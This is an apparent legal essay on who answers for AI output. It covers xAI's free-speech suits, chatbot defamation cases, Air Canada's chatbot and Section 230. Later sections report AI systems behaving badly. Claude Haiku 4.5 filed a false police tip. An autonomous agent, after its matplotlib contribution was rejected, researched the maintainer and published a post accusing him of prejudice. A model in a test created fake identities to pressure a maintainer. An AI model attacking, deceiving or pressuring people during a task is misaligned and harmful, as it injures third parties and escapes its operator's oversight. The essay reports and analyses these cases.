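Three women testified for the bill. A man all three had known and trusted had used AI to make sexual images of them and dozens of others. One of the women said he had taken a family photo from her private Facebook page. Legislators voted 197 to 1 for the bill. The state also cited an estimate that Grok had generated about 3 million sexualised images, including 23,000 that appeared to show children, in the 11 days after the social network X launched a Grok-based image-editing feature.

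xAI sued the state's attorney general, Keith Ellison, on July 27, 2026. Two days later it asked for a temporary restraining order, which would have blocked the law at once for a short time. The law was due to take effect on August 1, and the governor had signed it in early May. In its order of July 31 refusing the request, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota (2026) wrote that such a delay "suggests that harm is not immediate".

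On September 4 Judge Donovan Frank also refused a preliminary injunction, which would have blocked the law for the rest of the case. He held that xAI had not shown irreparable harm, meaning harm that money can't later put right. He wrote that the public interest "tips steeply" towards the state, as quoted in the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026). He did not discuss whether xAI was likely to win its First Amendment claim, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*.

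xAI appealed the same day. On October 2 the federal appeals court for the Eighth Circuit blocked the law for the duration of the appeal. The judges did so in a single sentence and gave no reasons, as Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026) recounts. Judges who receive such a request usually consider the chances of success, so they may have found xAI's free speech claim fairly strong. They may also simply have disagreed with Frank about the delay, a finding that xAI disputed on appeal according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026). Neither Frank nor the appeals court explained whether an image generated by Grok is speech. The Eighth Circuit does not seem to have decided the appeal by early December.

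### Whose right each argument asserts

Jeff Kosseff, a First Amendment scholar who was about to join the University of Minnesota's law faculty, discussed the case in MPR News' *First Amendment questions at center of lawsuit against Minnesota's AI nudification ban*. He said the courts would have to decide who has First Amendment rights when someone uses AI: the company, the person who writes the prompt or the person who receives the result. He guessed that the answer would be a combination and that clear guidance would take quite a few years.

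| Argument | Whose right | Main answer to it |
|---|---|---|
| Colorado would make xAI change Grok's message | The company's | The output may not be xAI's message, and the law was about decisions such as hiring |
| Colorado would make xAI disclose facts about its systems | The company's | States can often require businesses to disclose facts |
| Colorado's law burdens people who express themselves with Grok | Users' | xAI would have to be allowed to speak for them |
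| Minnesota's ban covers satire and pictures of consenting adults | Users' | Users can sue for themselves, or make the pictures another way |
| AI systems give people information they want | Readers' and viewers' | No human may have written or chosen it |

In its *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI's Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026), the Minnesota Attorney General's Office argued that xAI had no First Amendment interest at stake and that "its users do". It noted that xAI calls Grok Imagine, its image generator, a "tool" and a "product", and describes the output as "images and videos that users create". xAI had cited an earlier Minnesota case in which the U.S. Supreme Court struck down a special tax on newspapers' ink and paper. The state answered that newspapers speak for themselves, whereas xAI only supplies a tool to people who may speak.

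The newspaper case does not settle the matter. A ban on selling paint would restrict painters even if the paint company was not expressing anything itself. Whether the company could sue on the painters' behalf would then be a question of third-party standing, as in *Garcia*. xAI relied on a special rule for overbroad laws, which lets a litigant challenge a whole law because it restricts too much of other people's protected speech.

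Minnesota replied that xAI was a poor representative for its users because it opposes what they want to do. The company forbids them to nudify real people, told the court that it had suspended 50,000 accounts in 2026, and has begun suing users who evade its restrictions. This is a good argument about the images that xAI forbids. But xAI was also speaking for users who want images it might be willing to sell them, such as one of a politician as a shirtless strongman, and it may well share those users' interests.

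Kosseff thought xAI had strong arguments that the law is too broad. He noted that a company is liable even if the person in the picture consented, and even if the company did not know about the picture or had tried to prevent it. As he read it, the law counts the inner thigh as an intimate part and applies to satire of public officials. He also thought Minnesota was in a better position to defend its law than California had been with its law on deceptive election material, much of which was struck down because it restricted political speech.

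Minnesota's answer on satire is not entirely consistent. It argued that the law exempts parody because nobody would believe a parody was real, but also that a satirist could lawfully make the strongman picture in Photoshop, which would be unnecessary if parody were exempt. Its claim that the law regulates only a tool, not content, is also weak, because nobody can tell whether a picture breaks the law without looking at what it shows. Minnesota makes a stronger point when it notes that the First Amendment does not protect child sexual abuse images or obscenity. Because xAI is challenging the whole law, it has to show that the ban's unconstitutional applications are substantial compared with its legitimate ones.

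xAI's arguments in Minnesota, as the state's brief presents them, are mostly about the people who make pictures and not those who look at them. That is understandable, since few people would defend a right to see fake nude pictures of strangers. The argument about readers suits Colorado better. Inserra quotes Greg Lukianoff, the head of FIRE, who calls AI systems "in an important sense, the new libraries". A library's readers lose something if the state makes it remove books, whoever chose the books. But the comparison assumes that people may claim a right to text no person wrote, on which Salib and Atkinson's group disagree.

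### Claiming the message and blaming the user

In its Colorado suit, xAI described Grok's output as xAI's own message, while in its Minnesota suit it described pictures that its users create. SpaceX, which owns xAI, had warned investors that outsiders might use its AI to spread "illegal, inaccurate, defamatory or harmful content" and that it might have no control over them. This raises the question of whether a developer can claim a model's output when a state wants to regulate it and disown the same output when it hurts somebody.

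The two positions are not strictly contradictory, because xAI may shape the content of Grok's answers about politics more than it shapes Grok Imagine's edits of a user's photograph. Minnesota has a similar problem. It argued that the users are the ones with a speech interest, but also that nudification is so automatic that a person's expressive contribution is "irrelevant". If that contribution is irrelevant, it is hard to see why the users have a speech interest in the result.

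xAI's best reply is that a developer and a user may both contribute to one expression. Inserra suggests this when he says users decide what to create and developers decide how the model will respond. The law already recognises expression with several contributors. In *New York Times v. Sullivan*, civil rights campaigners placed an advertisement that the newspaper printed. An Alabama official sued the newspaper and four ministers whose names appeared in the advertisement, and the Supreme Court protected all of them without having to identify a single speaker.

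This reply saves the free speech claim but makes it harder for the developer to deny responsibility. The newspaper could not have escaped the lawsuit by saying somebody else wrote the advertisement. A developer that says it shares in the expression can't easily argue that it had no part in it, though it can argue that the user is more to blame.

The reply also works better for some outputs than for others. If xAI trains Grok to answer bluntly about politics, it can plausibly claim the bluntness as its own, though the user chose the subject. But if a boy gets around xAI's restrictions and uses Grok to undress a classmate in a photograph, xAI cannot say that the picture expresses its views, because it says it forbids such pictures. Its real complaint is that the state holds it liable for what someone else did against its rules. That may be a good objection to liability without fault, and fear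 of such liability could lead a company to withdraw lawful features too, but neither point makes the picture xAI's speech.

Under SB 26-189, Colorado's replacement law, if an automated decision is discriminatory, the developer and the company that used the system each bear fault according to their part in the violation. A developer is not liable for a use it did not intend. A court could divide responsibility this way without deciding whether the output was speech.

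Dividing responsibility is harder when an agent acts between the user and the result. Suppose the novelist's agent, told only to "promote my book", used an image generator to make a humiliating fake picture of the hostile reviewer. The novelist could truthfully deny asking for the picture, so the generator's developer could not attribute it to a person's request. In a related argument for regulating the technology itself, Minnesota said that criminal laws against such images work only if the offending user is "a human who is identifiable" and within the state's reach. An agent that chose to make the picture is not a human, even if the police can identify the novelist who started it.

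## Defamation and other false statements that no human wrote

The reviewer whom the novelist's agent accused of taking bribes would probably sue for defamation, which compensates people for false statements that damage their reputation. The details vary by state. *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (Adams, 2026) lists the elements under Delaware law: the statement is defamatory, it refers to the plaintiff, the defendant published it to someone else, that person would understand it to be defamatory, and it caused injury. One recipient is enough, so a chatbot's answer to a single user can count as published.

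Nothing in this list requires a human author. The difficulty is with fault, which American plaintiffs must also prove.

### What counts as fault

Since *New York Times v. Sullivan*, public officials suing for defamation have had to prove actual malice, meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. The Supreme Court later extended the rule to other public figures, and in *St. Amant v. Thompson* (1968) it explained that a reckless defendant is one who in fact had serious doubts about the statement's truth. The plaintiff must prove actual malice by clear and convincing evidence. The standard is lower for a private person, which the reviewer probably is. Under *Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974), each state may choose its own standard for private people as long as it doesn't impose liability without fault, and most states require negligence, meaning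 a failure to take the care a reasonable publisher would take.

When a newspaper prints a false accusation, a jury can ask what the reporter knew and what the editor should have checked. Before an AI model writes a particular sentence, nobody at the company has checked it or has any belief about whether it is true, but the company knows that its model will sometimes state falsehoods about real people. Much of the litigation so far is about whether that general knowledge is enough to show fault, or whether the plaintiff has to identify a person who knew about the specific falsehood.

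### Walters v. OpenAI

In 2023, the journalist Fred Riehl gave ChatGPT a link and asked about a lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun rights group on whose board he sat. According to ABA Journal, ChatGPT first answered that it could not open the link, and it gave a false answer only after further queries. It told Riehl that the suit accused Mark Walters, a radio host who also spoke for the foundation, of embezzling its money. ChatGPT had made this up, and its training data ended before the lawsuit began. Riehl found out within about an hour and a half that the accusation was untrue, and he never published it.

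Walters sued OpenAI. Judge Tracie Cason refused to dismiss the case in January 2024 but did not explain her decision in detail, as The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Lets First AI Libel Case Go Forward* noted. In May 2025, after both sides had gathered evidence, she ruled for OpenAI.

Cason first found that the output had no defamatory meaning. Under Georgia law, a plaintiff must show that a reader could reasonably take the statement to describe actual facts (Loeb & Loeb, 2025). Cason considered a reader in Riehl's position, who knew from experience that ChatGPT invents things and had repeatedly seen OpenAI's warnings. In its terms, quoted by AEI, OpenAI tells users not to rely on the output as a "sole source of truth". Cason concluded that such a reader would not have believed the accusation without checking it. She added that because Riehl didn't believe the accusation, it could not defame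 Walters.

She also found no fault on OpenAI's part. Walters had argued that OpenAI was negligent to release ChatGPT at all, knowing that it would make mistakes. Cason replied that this would be strict liability, since a developer could take every precaution and still lose. Walters had offered no evidence of what a careful company in OpenAI's position would have done differently. As a public figure, he also needed to prove actual malice, but OpenAI's expert testified that the company led the industry in its efforts to reduce false output, and Walters did not rebut this.

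The last ground was damages. Walters admitted that he had suffered none, and he could not claim punitive damages because he had not requested a retraction.

*ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, on Eric Goldman's blog, draws only limited lessons from the ruling because the plaintiff had no losses, no expert and only one reader, who was sceptical. A better-prepared plaintiff might show, for instance, that a company could have made its model check accusations of crime against a source at little cost. Goldman also pointed out that if courts measure care by the industry's standards, OpenAI more or less sets the standard it has to meet.

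The part about warnings could matter most, because if a standard warning always defeats a claim, no claim against a chatbot's maker will succeed. But Cason was considering a reader who had seen the warnings and knew the subject, and her reasoning hardly applies to an agent that posts in public. The people who read the novelist's forum never agreed to OpenAI's terms, and they may not know that software wrote the post. Her point about belief is also doubtful as a general rule, since a newspaper that called a man an embezzler would not escape liability just because its first reader was a friend of his who didn't believe it.

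### Starbuck v. Google and the chatbot's confession

In October 2025 Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist and filmmaker, sued Google in Delaware for $15 million, according to PPC Land. His complaint lists 22 statements that Google's AI tools made about him between August 14 and October 17. They included claims that he had been accused of raping a minor, that a fictitious ex-wife had accused him of stalking, and that he had pleaded guilty after shooting a man in the leg. He says the tools made up all of this, along with the sources they cited, and Google doesn't contend that any of it is true.

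Starbuck, who is treated as a public figure for now, has two theories of actual malice. One relies on the AI's statements about itself. He alleges that it admitted to a "deliberate, engineered bias" meant to damage people Google's executives disagree with politically, and that it gave 2,843,917 as the number of users who had received falsehoods about him. Google answered that he could not accuse the AI of routinely misrepresenting the truth and then ask the court to believe it on these points.

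On July 24, 2026, Adams refused to dismiss the case. In Delaware, a case survives a motion to dismiss if the plaintiff could conceivably win. Adams would not rule out that the AI tracks its users, understands its own programming and had reported accurately on both, though she acknowledged that the theory might be "sensational".

The confession is very weak evidence. A language model generates an answer about its own design in the same way as any other answer, and a chatbot does not ordinarily have access to other users' conversations. The figure is not more credible for being exact, because invented figures are often exact. Google also suspects that Starbuck's own prompts led the AI to say this. Google's records should show whether there was a plan to defame conservatives, and if they did show one, Starbuck would no longer need the confession.

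Even a sincere confession from the AI would not be enough. Adams cites a rule that a plaintiff suing an organisation must show that the people in it who were responsible for the publication had the required state of mind. So the AI's statement can at most be a clue to what somebody at Google intended.

Starbuck's other theory, that Google had notice, is much stronger. He complained publicly on X in December 2023, tagging Google's chief executive among others. A Google employee wrote to him that day. In February 2024 she told him that she had tried to help without success and had resigned. Google's legal department then received letters from him dated July 31 and August 12, 2025. The first of the 22 statements came two days after the second letter.

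Google objected that the complaint did not describe the contents of the letters, and that the letters had gone to lawyers rather than to the engineers who could fix the problem. Adams left both points for later. Google had said publicly that the claims mostly concerned errors it dealt with in 2023 in Bard, its earlier chatbot, but every statement in the suit dates from 2025.

Adams distinguished *Walters* because Cason had ruled on evidence there, while in this case nobody had yet shown which warnings Google's users saw. She did not decide whether AI output can be defamatory, because Google had assumed, for its motion only, that it can. The parties can now demand evidence from each other. There seems to have been no later ruling as of early December 2026.

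### Burk's objection, and where else fault can lie

Google passed over a more basic defence by making that assumption. Dan Burk, the law professor who compared AI text to patterns in clouds, sets it out in *Asemic Defamation* (2024). Asemic writing is an art form that looks like script but has no fixed meaning. Burk argues that AI text is similar, because a model puts words together by statistical association and only the reader supplies a meaning. On this view, there is no speaker whose state of mind a court could examine, and arguably no statement that could defame anyone.

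Burk is right that nobody meant the sentence about Walters, but defamation law has never depended wholly on what an author meant. In *Hulton v. Jones* (1910), an English newspaper had published a comic sketch about a churchwarden called Artemus Jones, seen in Dieppe with a woman who was not his wife. The writer said he had made the character up, but a real barrister named Artemus Jones sued the newspaper and won because people who knew him thought the sketch was about him.

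American courts could not simply follow *Hulton* today, because it imposed liability without fault. The case is an answer to Burk on whether a statement that nobody meant can be defamatory, but it leaves open who was at fault.

One answer is that fault can lie in how a company designed the system. Eugene Volokh argued in *Large Libel Models?* (2023) that private people should be able to sue a company for negligently leaving out reasonable safeguards. For example, a program can compare a quotation with its supposed source, and a jury can assess a company's decision to omit that check. Fault can also lie in deployment, since the same model might be harmless as a drafting aid but reckless to use for publishing accusations under a stranger's name.

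The third possibility, on which Starbuck relies, is failure to act after notice. This is old law. In *Hellar v. Bianco* (1952), somebody had written an insulting message about a woman on the wall of a tavern's toilet. Her husband told the bartender, who said he was busy and would remove it when he got around to it. A California appeals court held that a jury could find that the tavern's owners had published the message by leaving it there, even though they hadn't written it.

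Two further cases against Google test this idea. According to ASIS International, the German ruling on Google's AI summaries concerned false statements about two publishers, who had already sent a cease-and-desist letter but got no correction. In Illinois, James Keene, an author and former FBI operative, is suing over summaries that said he was serving a life sentence for murder. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) reports that a judge let part of the case proceed in September. Keene says Google privately apologised in 2025 and blamed an unknown AI error.

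Keene's case also shows a weakness in relying on notice. His amended complaint includes new statements, among them a July 2026 summary that called him a successful dealer in drugs and guns and a September one that called him a former drug "kingpin". He says both are false. A company that knows its system invents murders does not necessarily know that it will also invent gun sales. Blocking one sentence is fairly easy, but a model can produce another falsehood about the same person the next day. Courts will have to decide whether a complaint puts a company on notice of one false claim or of a system that is unreliable about a particular person.

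Tone, the FIRE writer, objects that a newspaper can review every sentence before printing it and an AI developer cannot. He predicts that developers who fear lawsuits will block whole subjects. Tone accepts that repeated warnings could help show that harm was foreseeable, but he thinks courts should still be reluctant to create new duties of care for speech. His worry is reasonable for negligent design claims, which could cover anything a model writes, but it has less force against a duty to correct a specific false accusation. Even that duty carries a risk, because someone who did embezzle money could also write to Google and insist that he is innocent.

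### Air Canada and the rules for operators

The defendants in the cases discussed so far were developers, whose systems mostly answered users' questions. Operators use a system to act on their own behalf. The best-known ruling against an operator is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), from a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia.

After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved relatives. It replied that passengers could buy a ticket and apply for the reduction within 90 days, but it linked to a page stating that the airline did not give the discount after travel. Air Canada refused to pay. It told the tribunal that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot.

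The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this to suggest that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and called it a remarkable submission. The chatbot was part of Air Canada's website, and the airline was responsible for everything there. Rivers found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation, which covers careless false statements that someone reasonably relies on. He awarded about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees.

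No other court has to follow this decision, and the facts made it an easy case. Air Canada had put the chatbot on its own site to talk about its own fares. The novelist's agent, by contrast, made a claim about a stranger on somebody else's forum, and the victim was not a customer who relied on that claim.

An employer is liable for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. If the novelist had hired a publicist who knowingly invented the story about bribes, the reviewer could sue them both, the publicist for knowingly lying and the novelist as the publicist's employer. But an AI agent is not an employee. The American Law Institute's 2006 restatement of agency law treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. People are responsible for how they use their tools, but the reviewer can't base the novelist's liability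 on the agent's knowledge or carelessness, because a tool has neither.

The reviewer would probably have to prove that the novelist was careless. American law counts negligent communication as publication, so the novelist could not defend themselves by saying they never meant to post the accusation. The jury could ask whether a reasonable person would let software publish posts about named people without reading them first, and what the novelist knew about how the agent tended to behave. The warnings that helped OpenAI in *Walters* would hurt the novelist, because someone who has read that the output may be false and needs checking has a poor excuse for letting an agent publish it unchecked.

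If the novelist finds the accusation the next morning and leaves it up, the case becomes much simpler, because a human has now read it, can remove it and may well doubt it. The tavern's owners in *Hellar* were in the same position.

In a 2026 fraud case, a federal judge was not persuaded by a version of the argument that an operator can stay ignorant by making sure never to look. Meta said that only software had reviewed certain scam advertisements. The judge replied that Meta had chosen to use such tools and could not claim "it had no idea what was going on" as a result. *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026), on Eric Goldman's blog, criticizes the judge for never properly considering when a machine knows something. That is a fair criticism, though the judge could have reached the same result without settling that question, by asking whether Meta had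 arranged not to know. Similarly, under the Supreme Court's approach to actual malice, failing to investigate isn't reckless in itself, but deliberately avoiding the truth can be.

### Section 230 and text that a model generates

Section 230, a federal statute from 1996, usually protects websites from such lawsuits because it bars treating a website or its users as the publisher or speaker of information that another "information content provider" supplied. The reviewer therefore has little hope of winning damages from the forum. But the statute defines a content provider as anyone responsible, even in part, for creating or developing the information, which seems to include a company whose model writes the text.

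Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested as much during a Supreme Court argument in 2023. According to GZERO Media, he said that AI generates poetry and polemics, which he thought went "beyond picking, choosing, analyzing, or digesting content". The clearest ruling so far came in *Bouck*, the fraud case against Meta. Scammers had promoted Chinese penny stocks on Facebook, and investors alleged that Meta's advertising tool had used AI to expand the scammers' text. In March 2026 the judge refused to apply Section 230 at that stage because the added language was "still the creation of Meta". The same day he applied it in a companion case, *Suddeth*, where the plaintiffs complained only that Meta's algorithms had spread scam advertisements. He dismissed *Bouck* in June, but only because federal securities law barred the investors' state claims.

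Baran, Kim and Halberstadter think *Bouck* was wrong because what the tool writes depends on what users ask for, and because it works the same way for honest and dishonest advertisers. Their argument is reasonable for scammers who typed in a false promise and received a more polished one. It is much weaker for ChatGPT's answer about Walters, because Riehl had asked for a summary and supplied no accusation of embezzlement. Krista Baughman, one of Starbuck's lawyers, argued in the *Daily Journal* that Section 230 should not protect against liability for a falsehood that did not exist in any form until a chatbot published it.

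Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026) still treats the matter as undecided, and notes that another ruling preserved a platform's protection when it used generative AI to moderate posts. Senator Josh Hawley proposed a bill to expressly deny AI companies Section 230 immunity, but Senator Ted Cruz blocked it, according to Fortune (2025). Tellingly, Google did not mention Section 230 among its three arguments for dismissing Starbuck's suit.

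Operators might have a better argument than developers, though no court seems to have considered it. Section 230 also protects users, and courts have applied it to people who repost what others wrote. The novelist could argue that the accusation came from another content provider, the developer, and that the instruction "promote my book" contributed nothing to the lie. The developer would reply that it had never heard of the reviewer. If the court decided that neither of them was responsible for creating the post, there would be no other provider, and Section 230 would not protect the novelist. The forum might lose its protection for the same reason. A court would have good reason to avoid that result by holding that whoever sent the agent out to write was at least partly responsible for what it wrote.

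### California's AB 316

Since January 1, 2026, California's AB 316 has barred one defence in lawsuits over harm allegedly caused by an AI system. A defendant who developed, modified or used the system may not argue that it "autonomously caused the harm". The law covers the novelist as well as the developer, and it would bar the argument that Rivers found remarkable.

It still lets the defendant bring any other defence, including evidence about causation, whether the harm was foreseeable and other people's share of the fault. The reviewer must also still prove everything that defamation law requires. In a California court, the novelist's lawyer would argue that nobody could have foreseen the accusation, instead of arguing that the agent decided to make it. Unlike the claim that the agent decided, the claim about foreseeability depends on evidence. If agents told to promote things often attack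 critics, the novelist should have foreseen the accusation.

### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

In July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was labelled as spam. In October, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites. It called the impact minimal and suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations. Fortune reported that month that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

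Anthropic was both the developer and the operator here, so it could not blame a customer's instructions, as a developer usually can, or another company's training, as an operator might. The law on false statements is still hard to apply. Laws against false police reports generally punish people who know that the report is false, and Anthropic described the action as unintended. A duty to act after notice does little good while nobody has noticed the statement. The useful duty for this kind of statement is to monitor what an agent sends, and the police were complaining about a lack of such monitoring.

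No version of a free speech defence would work for the tip. Anthropic would not want to claim the tip as its own message, and detectives have no interest in receiving invented evidence.

### Must whoever claims the words answer for them?

The obvious response to xAI's positions in Colorado and Minnesota is that if a company claims a model's output as its own speech, it should be responsible for that output when it injures someone.

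A federal appeals court used similar reasoning in *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024). A ten-year-old girl had died after trying a choking challenge shown in a video that TikTok recommended to her. Relying on *Moody v. NetChoice*, the court concluded that the recommendation was TikTok's own speech, so Section 230, which concerns other people's information, did not protect it. Critics answer that Congress wrote Section 230 to protect companies that make editorial choices about others' posts, so a platform can consistently claim both First Amendment and Section 230 protection. That reply is persuasive for a feed, but it would not help a company that claimed to be the author of its model's output, because the output would then not be someone else's information.

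But a developer doesn't become liable for an AI's words just by claiming them as its own. The *New York Times* never denied publishing the advertisement in *Sullivan*, and it still won. A developer that accepts authorship is in the position of an ordinary publisher, protected by the same fault rules.

The argument fails altogether against a company that relies on its readers' rights, as Character Technologies did, because such a company does not have to claim the output as its own speech. *The Listener's First Amendment* defends claims based on readers' rights but would still have courts examine falsity and fault as they would for any publisher.

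A defence based on readers' interests could affect the standard of fault in a defamation case. Readers gain little from a false accusation, but they lose when fear of a lawsuit also keeps true statements from them. A developer could therefore ask for the actual malice rule on behalf of its readers while denying that it is the speaker, though Salib would reject that argument. In *Walters*, Cason applied the rule without discussing whose speech it protected.

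Disowning the words doesn't remove liability either. Air Canada denied responsibility for what its chatbot said and still had to pay Moffatt. An employer is liable for a delivery driver's crash even though the employer wasn't driving. The novelist could truthfully say that the accusation was not their speech and still owe the reviewer damages for letting an agent post it without reading it first.

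The novelist would have a harder time claiming the agent's forty posts praising the novel as a personal message while disowning only the one about bribes, because the agent wrote all forty-one in response to the same three-word prompt.

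## The matplotlib incident: an agent that called a rejected contribution discrimination

In February 2026 a real agent acted much like the novelist's agent. It published a post attacking a named person who had blocked its task. If its operator is telling the truth, no human had read the post before the agent published it. The target was Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib, a free charting library for the Python programming language. The agent accused him of prejudice against AI contributors. Its operator later published the file that defined the agent's character, which included an instruction to champion free speech.

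### The rejected code and the post about Shambaugh

Anyone can propose a change to matplotlib by submitting a "pull request" on GitHub, the website where the project keeps its code, and a maintainer decides whether to accept it. NDTV's *AI Bot Tries to Publicly Shame Developer After Its Code Gets Rejected* reports that an account called crabby-rathbun submitted one on February 10. The account belonged to an agent named MJ Rathbun, which ran on OpenClaw, free software that lets a language model work for days on somebody's computer with little supervision. The agent had replaced a slow function with a faster one in three places and measured a 36% drop in running time, from 20.63 to 13.18 microseconds.

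Shambaugh closed the pull request, saying that the task was meant for human contributors. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, he explains that coding agents had brought a surge of poor contributions to projects like his. Matplotlib therefore required any new code to have a human in the loop who could show that they understood the change.

The agent replied on GitHub that Shambaugh should "judge the code, not the coder". It told him that his prejudice was hurting matplotlib (Willison, 2026) and linked to a post of about 1,100 words on its own website. In the post, the agent wrote that he had felt threatened by a machine that could do his work, had "lashed out" and was protecting his "little fiefdom". It had also searched elsewhere online for personal information about him, which it used to argue that he was better than this.

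The agent's second post, *Two Hours of War* (Rathbun, 2026), reads like a report on a campaign. The agent described searching Shambaugh's record and finding at least seven performance improvements of his own that the project had accepted. One was a 25% speedup, so the agent called him a hypocrite for rejecting its 36% speedup. Under the heading "Counterattack", it listed writing the first post and linking to it from the closed pull request. Its lessons included "Research is weaponizable" and "Don't accept discrimination quietly", and it planned to record future incidents "to build a case for AI contributor rights".

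Shambaugh replied on GitHub that a public accusation of prejudice was a wholly inappropriate response to a closed pull request, and that whoever had deployed the agent was responsible for its conduct. The agent then apologised in a post whose URL has the same date as the attack. Longterm Wiki's *Matplotlib Truce and Lessons Learned* preserves the text, in which the agent wrote "I crossed a line", accepted that maintainers have good reasons to limit contributions, and said it should have asked for clarification. But the original accusation stayed online, and the agent kept submitting code to other projects.

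### The 59-hour run and the operator's account

With help from a reader, Shambaugh collected the agent's GitHub activity records and found that it had worked at regular intervals, day and night, from Tuesday evening to Friday morning. The run lasted 59 hours, and the attack came about eight hours in.

The operator later came forward anonymously. In the account Shambaugh published, the operator described the agent as a "social experiment" to see whether it could contribute to scientific software. The operator told it to find bugs in open-source projects, fix them and submit the fixes. It was also told to check GitHub regularly for replies and to blog about its work and its dealings with people there. The agent ran on a separate virtual machine with its own accounts, and the operator switched it between models from several companies so that no one company could see everything it did.

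The operator's messages to the agent were mostly five to ten words long. When the agent reported that somebody had commented on its work, the operator usually answered "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before it was posted. (One sentence of the operator's account reads "I did tell it what to say or how to respond", but the denials before and after it suggest a missing "not".) After the agent mentioned the negative feedback, the operator told it only to "act more professional".

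The agent kept running for six more days, and the operator did not explain why. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open source developer* quotes a conditional apology: "If this 'experiment' personally harmed you, I apologize." Shambaugh asked the operator to shut the agent down, and its GitHub account then became inactive.

Shambaugh compared three explanations and put odds on each.

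| Explanation | Shambaugh's odds | Some of the evidence for it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent wrote and published the post without direction | 75% | It researched and wrote two long posts faster than a person could have |
| The operator ordered or approved the post | 20% | The operator is anonymous, could message the agent at any time and waited six days to come forward |
| A person wrote the post while posing as an agent | 5% | A Tsinghua University study estimated that people posing as bots produced 54% of the activity on Moltbook, a social network for agents |

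The 59-hour run is good evidence against the third explanation, because hardly anyone works at regular intervals for two and a half days. It is much weaker evidence against the second, because an operator who slept through most of the run could still have typed one sentence in the eighth hour, and the GitHub records would look the same. Shambaugh also noticed that the operator's account has spelling mistakes and curly apostrophes, while the agent's posts have straight apostrophes. That suggests different writers, but it doesn't show whether one gave the other an order.

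The agent's later behaviour is more helpful. It apologised and, as far as Shambaugh knows, attacked nobody else, which would be odd if its operator had wanted to stir up trouble. But an operator who had ordered the attack would have good reason to deny it, and no outsider has seen the private messages. Shambaugh's odds seem reasonable, but the case that nobody directed the attack depends a good deal on an anonymous person's word.

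### What the persona file told the agent

OpenClaw keeps an agent's character in a file called SOUL.md, which the agent reads at the start of each session. Shambaugh quotes the default version, which includes the line "You're becoming someone" and an invitation for the agent to rewrite the file as it learns who it is. MJ Rathbun's version went further, describing the agent as "a scientific programming God" with instructions to "have strong opinions" and "call things out".

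The file did include instructions for the agent to hold its ground. The section headed "Don't stand down" included the line "If you're right, **you're right**!" and a warning not to let "humans or AI bully or intimidate you". The file also included the instruction "Always support the USA 1st ammendment [sic] and right of free speech".

The file contained no instruction to attack people. Its "The Only Real Rule" section prohibited being "an asshole" and leaking private information, but called everything else "fair game". Shambaugh thought the file was most remarkable for how ordinary it was. It contained none of the elaborate tricks that people usually need to make a model misbehave despite its safety training.

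It isn't clear who wrote "Don't stand down" and "Champion Free Speech". The operator could not say when the lines entered the file or changed, and mentioned that the agent had spent time on Moltbook early on. Shambaugh suspects that the operator wrote some lines and the agent added or altered others. He thinks the misspelled "ammendment" sounds human, which is plausible because language models rarely misspell common words by accident. A person may therefore have typed the free speech line and either forgotten it or preferred not to admit it.

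Any claim the operator might make depends partly on who wrote the agent's combative character. An operator who deliberately wrote it has at least chosen a tone, but one who finds it in a file that the agent rewrote has chosen very little. The second operator is still hardly less to blame, because the default file included an instruction for the agent to edit it, and an operator can read a page of plain English in a minute.

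### How an agent comes to complain of discrimination

The agent defended its actions with rights language, such as "discrimination" and "prejudice", possibly because its model had learned from similar human arguments. A language model learns to continue text by training on enormous amounts of human writing, including many disputes in which people say they were shut out because of who they are, and quarrels among programmers over rejected code. Later training makes some responses more likely than others, but the model can still write in those styles.

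The persona file described the character the model should write as: a brilliant programmer who doesn't back down, calls things out and won't let anybody bully it. When Shambaugh closed the pull request, he gave a reason that concerned the contributor, not the code. In human writing, a proud and capable person who gets that sort of answer very often complains of prejudice, and a model continuing the story in character will tend to do the same. This agent also had a blog, a standing instruction to write about its dealings on GitHub and an operator who didn't want it to ask first.

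None of these steps requires a grievance. A speechwriter can write a moving complaint for a client without feeling wronged, and the model could produce one with even less feeling behind it. The complaint is therefore poor evidence that the model felt something, because the same words would be likely either way, though this explanation doesn't prove that it felt nothing.

The agent's other writing supports this reading. Within about a day, it published a call to fight back after a rejection and an apology after criticism on GitHub, both conventional examples of their kind. People change their minds too, but a person who had planned a campaign for the rights of AI contributors would probably explain why they had dropped it. In a later comment about its operator's responsibility, quoted by Shambaugh, the agent wrote that "MJ" had deployed it and given it guidance, although MJ was its own name.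 It had confused itself with its operator, so its statements about its own motives deserve little weight.

The agent's vocabulary suggests that the free speech line in its instructions was not to blame. In its second post, and in the parts of the first that Shambaugh quotes, it complains of prejudice, discrimination and gatekeeping, not censorship. "Fight back" and "calling out the gatekeeping" are closer to the instructions not to stand down and to call things out. An agent can also pressure a maintainer without being told to be stubborn. In a July 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute, described in its *Incident Report* (2026), a model trying to solve a hacking exercise created fake identities to pressure a real maintainer into approving malicious code.

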